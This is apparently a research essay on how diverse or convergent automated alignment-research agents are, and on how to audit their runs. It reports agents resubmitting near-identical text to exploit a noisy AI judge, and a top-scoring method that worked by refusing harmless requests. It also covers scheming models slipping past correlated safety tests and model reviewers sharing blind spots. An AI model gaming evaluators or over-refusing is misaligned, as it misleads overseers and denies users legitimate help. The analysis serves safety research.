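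### Ten problems and 1,601 methods

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested AARs on ten known alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, four Claude agents surveyed the published methods. Five AARs running on Claude Opus 4.8 then read the survey, proposed methods, trained a small open model with them and posted the scores to a shared forum and leaderboard. Each score was the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance that the method closed. The study also appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

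The top method for each failure also improved performance on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The AARs' best methods outscored the best of 30 proposals from 28 human researchers on all seven failures the humans covered. The comparison favours the AARs, because the humans could not revise their proposals after seeing a result and each AAR figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

One training method dominated for each failure. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used self-distillation, here training a model on its own answers that don't give in to the user. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization. If the remaining methods for each failure belong to one other family, the effective number of families is about 1.1 for sycophancy and 1.2 for power seeking. Spreading the remaining sycophancy methods evenly over seven families would raise the sycophancy figure to only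 1.15.

Pooling all ten failures hides most of this concentration. Of the 1,601 methods, 56% used supervised fine-tuning, 28% preference optimization and 14% self-distillation. If the remainder counts as one more family, the effective number of families is 2.8, more than twice the figure for sycophancy alone.

Finer labels would also raise the effective number. About 74% of the sycophancy methods used activation steering (pushing a model's internal activity in a chosen direction), typically to produce better answers for the model to learn from. Splitting self-distillation into methods with and without steering would raise the effective number from 1.1 to about 1.9.

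Chen and colleagues also tracked diversity over each run, using a separate list of seven to ten families for each failure. Evenness in a moving window of 41 methods stayed near 0.5, declining slightly. This is equivalent to 2.6 to 3.2 equally common families, depending on the length of the list. The evenness figure is compatible with the 98% because it uses different categories and averages over ten failures. Most runs converged on a single mechanism partway through, but those on privacy violation, hallucination and reward hacking stayed varied to the end.

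The categories in both studies came from Claude or relied on it. In the second study, a Claude agent built the families from a literature review, and the AARs had read a survey of much the same literature. A list made this way could easily lack a category for an approach missing from the survey.

The researchers conclude that breadth of exploration did not correlate with performance, because diversity stayed roughly flat while the best score kept rising. This is weak evidence, since a best-so-far score can never fall. They also interpret the first quarter of each run as the exploratory phase, because runs reached about 80% of their final score by then. But early gains are normal in any search. If each method's score were a random number between 0 and 1, the best of the first 40 would average 0.98.

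A better test used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests. Each team of five AARs started from one human proposal, five different proposals or no proposal, with seven runs of each kind. Teams with five proposals began with more variety (1.9 bits) than teams with one (1.5 bits). This advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the run all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, an effective number of 1.3. The scores of the three kinds of team were statistically indistinguishable.

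### How both results can hold

Assigned directions seem to have helped a great deal in the first study and not at all in the second. The experiments differed in several ways:

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues (jailbreaks) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | open, with few good methods | familiar, with established remedies |
| Shared reading | background and code for earlier methods | a detailed survey of published methods |
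| Directions | short and vague | complete written proposals |
| Agents per team | nine | five |
| Teams per condition | one | seven |
| Entropy measured over | agents at one moment | eleven consecutive methods |
| Did variety last? | yes | no, it was gone after about 20 methods |

The last row probably matters most. The jailbreak experiment shows that a varied start does not help when the team later converges. It did not test agents that stayed varied, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result.

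Exploration also helps more on some problems than on others. In weak-to-strong supervision, Wen and colleagues describe five successful methods that recovered between 62% and 93% of the performance gap. One searches the model's internal activity for a direction that tracks truth, and another trains first on the examples that the weak teacher is surest about. When several unfamiliar approaches can work, it is useful to assign agents to each. When a failure has a well-known remedy, most agents may do better by improving that remedy. *Ground, Iterate, Trace (2026)* cites a finding that more diverse ideas predict better performance in another setting, the machine-learning tasks of MLE-bench.

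Shared reading may explain why the jailbreak teams converged so fast, since every agent read the same survey before proposing anything. The forum is less likely to explain the difference between the studies, because both had one. It may still speed up convergence within a team, but in a test on sycophancy, the best score after 150 methods was lower without the forum (17.1%) than with it (23.3%). Each figure comes from a single run, however, and repeated runs varied by more than the gap between them.

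This variation between runs is also the main weakness of the first study. Its confidence intervals for entropy come from resampling agents within a team, but agents that read each other's findings are not independent. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems (2026)* likewise treats each proposal from a group of agents as a product of their shared history instead of an independent sample. With one team per condition, luck could account for some of the difference between 97% and 69%. A good next experiment would give each agent in several teams its own vague direction, require the agent to keep to it for a fixed time, and compare these teams with several undirected ones.

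### Reruns that reach the same place

A varied team can still repeat what another team would have done. The alignment team at the research organisation Arcadia Impact has seen this in its automated runs, in which four to six Claude agents submit findings to a shared leaderboard for up to 16 hours.

In one run, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. The scoring test was too easy, so the agents built harder tests and used them to improve their methods. This surprised the researchers, who repeated the run with one fewer agent. The new team also concluded that the test was too easy, built harder ones and tried strategies equivalent to the first team's.

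In another pair of runs, agents failed in the same way both times. They had to gather evidence that AI safety researchers are adopting Claude's opinions, and a language model scored their essay. In the first run, the agents collected little evidence. They worked out that the judge's scores were noisy and resubmitted nearly the same text, hoping for a lucky score. The rerun used a different Claude model, more time and no human intervention, but most of its agents did the same. Agents in both runs even found the same unusual piece of evidence, the share of code contributions to a popular AI testing framework that came from Claude.

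Two pairs of runs can't establish how often this happens, and any two teams given the same task and tools would be somewhat alike. The second pair also used two models from the same developer. But the coincidences are specific enough to suggest that starting another team may add less variety than expected for its cost. Measuring entropy within a run would not reveal this, so an audit also has to compare separate runs.

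### Whether hidden sameness matters for safety

A narrow search for a better benchmark score may do no more harm than slow progress, but the risk is greater when people use the results to decide whether an AI system is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical set of ten papers by AI agents, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, that error undermines the evidence in every paper.

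As a hypothetical example, suppose a scheming model has a 30% chance of passing each of ten papers' tests. If the tests were independent, it would pass all ten about six times in a million. Now suppose the tests share a theory that has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the model passes every test. Its chance of passing all ten rises to about 10%, and ten more papers that share the theory would not lower it below 10%.

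Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI research may be more correlated than human research because AI agents share weights, training data and training methods. They add that human reviewers share biases and that papers often share assumptions regardless of who writes them. Their argument is theoretical, but parts of it can be checked against the AAR studies.

The rules of the ten-failure study required every method to be a program that changed the target model and returned it for scoring, so all 1,601 proposals shared the framing that the remedy was a change to the model. The rules excluded other kinds of remedy, such as having a second system monitor the model's answers. Adding more families of training method would not have introduced these.

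The choice of benchmark narrows the problem further. When Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single benchmark for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the text a model processes), the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened the gap by 12% on a third. Three larger teams, each scored on a different jailbreak benchmark, proposed 1,188 methods in total. On average, the winning methods barely improved the measures their teams had not optimized.

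The researchers did anticipate one unwanted shortcut, which was to make a model safer by having it refuse harmless requests. In a week-long run on ten failures at once in a larger model, the top submission scored 48.0 but failed a check for excessive refusal. The best submission that passed scored 21.6. Without that check, the search would have selected a less helpful model, and the reported gain would have been much larger.

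Testing methods one at a time can also miss a weakness they share. The winning methods lowered the score for following instructions in all ten main runs. Each decline was within the margin of error, so none failed the check. But ten declines out of ten are hard to attribute to chance, even given that several runs used the same target model.

Unusual methods can differ from standard ones in ways that benchmarks miss. In two extra runs, one on power seeking and one on sycophancy, the researchers let agents train a method only if a language model judged it sufficiently surprising. The power-seeking method matched the ordinary winner on the benchmarks but was far safer in an automated audit with varied conversations. The sycophancy method did better than the ordinary winner on the benchmarks but worse in the audit. With only one run per failure, these results are a reason to test unusual methods,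 but they don't show that such methods are generally safer.

*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in general machine-learning research. In its experiments, agents edited training code and kept the edits that improved a score. Over 500 rounds, the text of the edits stayed as varied as before, but the number of clusters of edits with similar purposes fell by 50% to 70%. By round 300, the gains the agents saw were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the gains on other tests.

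The researchers' remedy steers agents towards neglected kinds of edit and blocks near-repeats. It slowed the loss of clusters and made the gains more genuine. But it also undoes changes when an outside test shows too little improvement, so the better results may not come from diversity alone. Many rounds of optimizing one score could also cause both the narrowing and the overfitting.

### Reviewers with the same blind spot

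If another model checks the agents' work, it may overlook the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the wrong answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Sharing a developer raised the agreement by only two to seven percentage points, and more accurate models had more similar errors.

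Adding reviewers therefore helps less than it should. If $k$ reviewers have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes them worth 2.2 reviewers. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that their ten judges were worth 3.5.

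Using models from different families only partly solves this. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the rate at which both accept one is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws. If their errors were independent, they would both miss the same 4% of flaws. In one of the tests, the errors of two models from the same family had an average correlation of 0.36, which would raise this shared share to 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26, the average for models from different families, would reduce it only to 8.2%. Halving each reviewer's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it to 4.2%. Mixing families also had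 little effect in the measured results. The rate of shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' judgements and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

Based on these studies, a Claude reviewer would probably miss some of a Claude agent's errors, and a reviewer from another company would probably miss many of them too. The studies provide less evidence about missing framings, because the researchers supplied the questions and checked the answers, while a gap in a research programme is often a question that nobody asked.

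### The case for convergence

Agents that have found a good method should use it, and on sycophancy the evidence supports the AARs' preference for self-distillation. When Chen and colleagues restricted agents to ordinary supervised fine-tuning with any data they liked, the best of more than 150 methods closed 4.5% of the gap. Allowing self-distillation raised this to 18.7%, and removing all restrictions raised it to 26.4%. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents switched from fine-tuning to preference optimization partway through, once it performed better, as a good researcher would.

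Human researchers also converge. For deception, the best human proposal and the best AAR method shared the core mechanism of training a model to give the same honest answers under pressure that it gives without pressure. On the two failures in the novelty test, language models scored the human proposals 36 and 41 out of 100 for novelty, compared with 39 and 42 for the AARs' ordinary winners.

Agents do not always analyse data more narrowly than people. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Codex and Claude Code whether immigration reduces support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Over 20 runs each, Codex matched the methodological diversity of the human teams, and Claude Code fitted nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex. Fitting more models does not necessarily mean using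 more approaches, and the researchers had fixed the question in advance. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that copies of one agent will always choose the same method.

Varied methods don't remove the risk that a prompt will bias the conclusions. When the study's prompt told Claude Code to look for support for the hypothesis, the share of runs that reported support rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates barely changed.

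Convergence is therefore efficient when the alternatives have been tested fairly and the score measures what matters. The sycophancy run alone would not meet the first condition. Only about 2% of its methods (roughly three in 150) avoided self-distillation, and only the separate restricted runs tested fine-tuning properly. The second condition is harder to meet in safety research, because some failures have no benchmark yet. Bowkis and colleagues point out that physicists widely believed in an ether that carried light until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. By contrast, developers who wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

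### How to audit a research run

An audit's categories should be written before the agents start, because a list written afterwards can easily reflect the agents' view of the problem. He et al. derived nine categories from 187 edits by other research systems and fixed the list before running their own experiments. A safety team could do the same with published work and proposals from people who have not seen the agents' ideas.

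Each proposal needs one label for its mechanism and another for its framing. For a proposal to reduce sycophancy, the mechanism might be self-distillation or preference optimization. The framing label would record the suspected cause, such as training that rewards agreement or a model that is unsure of its answer. It would also record where the remedy acts, such as the model's training, a separate monitor or the way an app presents answers. If every proposal has the same framing label, the team should check whether the agents chose that framing or the rules required it.

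Human proposals for the same brief provide a baseline, but full proposals are expensive. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, with up to eight hours per idea, 30 proposals could cost $36,000, twice as much as the whole weak-to-strong run. One-paragraph sketches are enough for labelling and cost far less. The comparison should cover both totals and any human categories that the agents never tried.

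A model from a different developer can do most of the blind labelling. Because models share errors, people should also label a sample, including some proposals on which that model agrees with the agents' own model. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes. A study by He and colleagues found good agreement between a language model's labels and those from simple keyword rules (a kappa of 0.84). Keyword rules have different weaknesses from a model's, though wording can mislead them.

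The labeller should work from a plain description that the agent wrote before seeing any results, and check it against the code. Arcadia Impact's researchers found that agents' descriptions of their own work became harder to understand as a run went on, so late summaries may be unusable.

The report should give both the number of categories and the effective number of categories, separately for mechanisms and framings, using pools of equal size. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes (2026)*, a team of ten agents with specialist roles produced 134.8 effective clusters from 200 submissions, compared with 41.1 for ten agents with identical prompts. This supports assigning different roles, but the clusters appear to depend on word frequencies, so some of the difference may be in wording.

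Researchers need to track these numbers throughout the run, both across agents at each step and over everything tried so far. Suppose nine agents work through nine families together, all trying the same one at each step. The effective number is 1 at any step but 9 over the whole run. If each agent stays in its own family, both figures are 9, although no agent has explored more than one family. The record should include failed and rejected proposals, since a list of successes can narrow because only a few kinds of method still improve the score.

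When the effective number falls, the auditor can check how many serious attempts each abandoned family received and whether scores on unseen tests are still rising. If a family had only two or three attempts, one or two agents can return to it while the rest continue with the leading method. This costs little, at about $4 an hour per agent for model use, plus computing. If scores on unseen tests have stopped rising while the leaderboard score climbs, the team should change the benchmarks before it pays for more methods. If a human proposal uses a framing that the rules exclude, the team has to change the rules or start a separate project, because no agent in the current run can try it.
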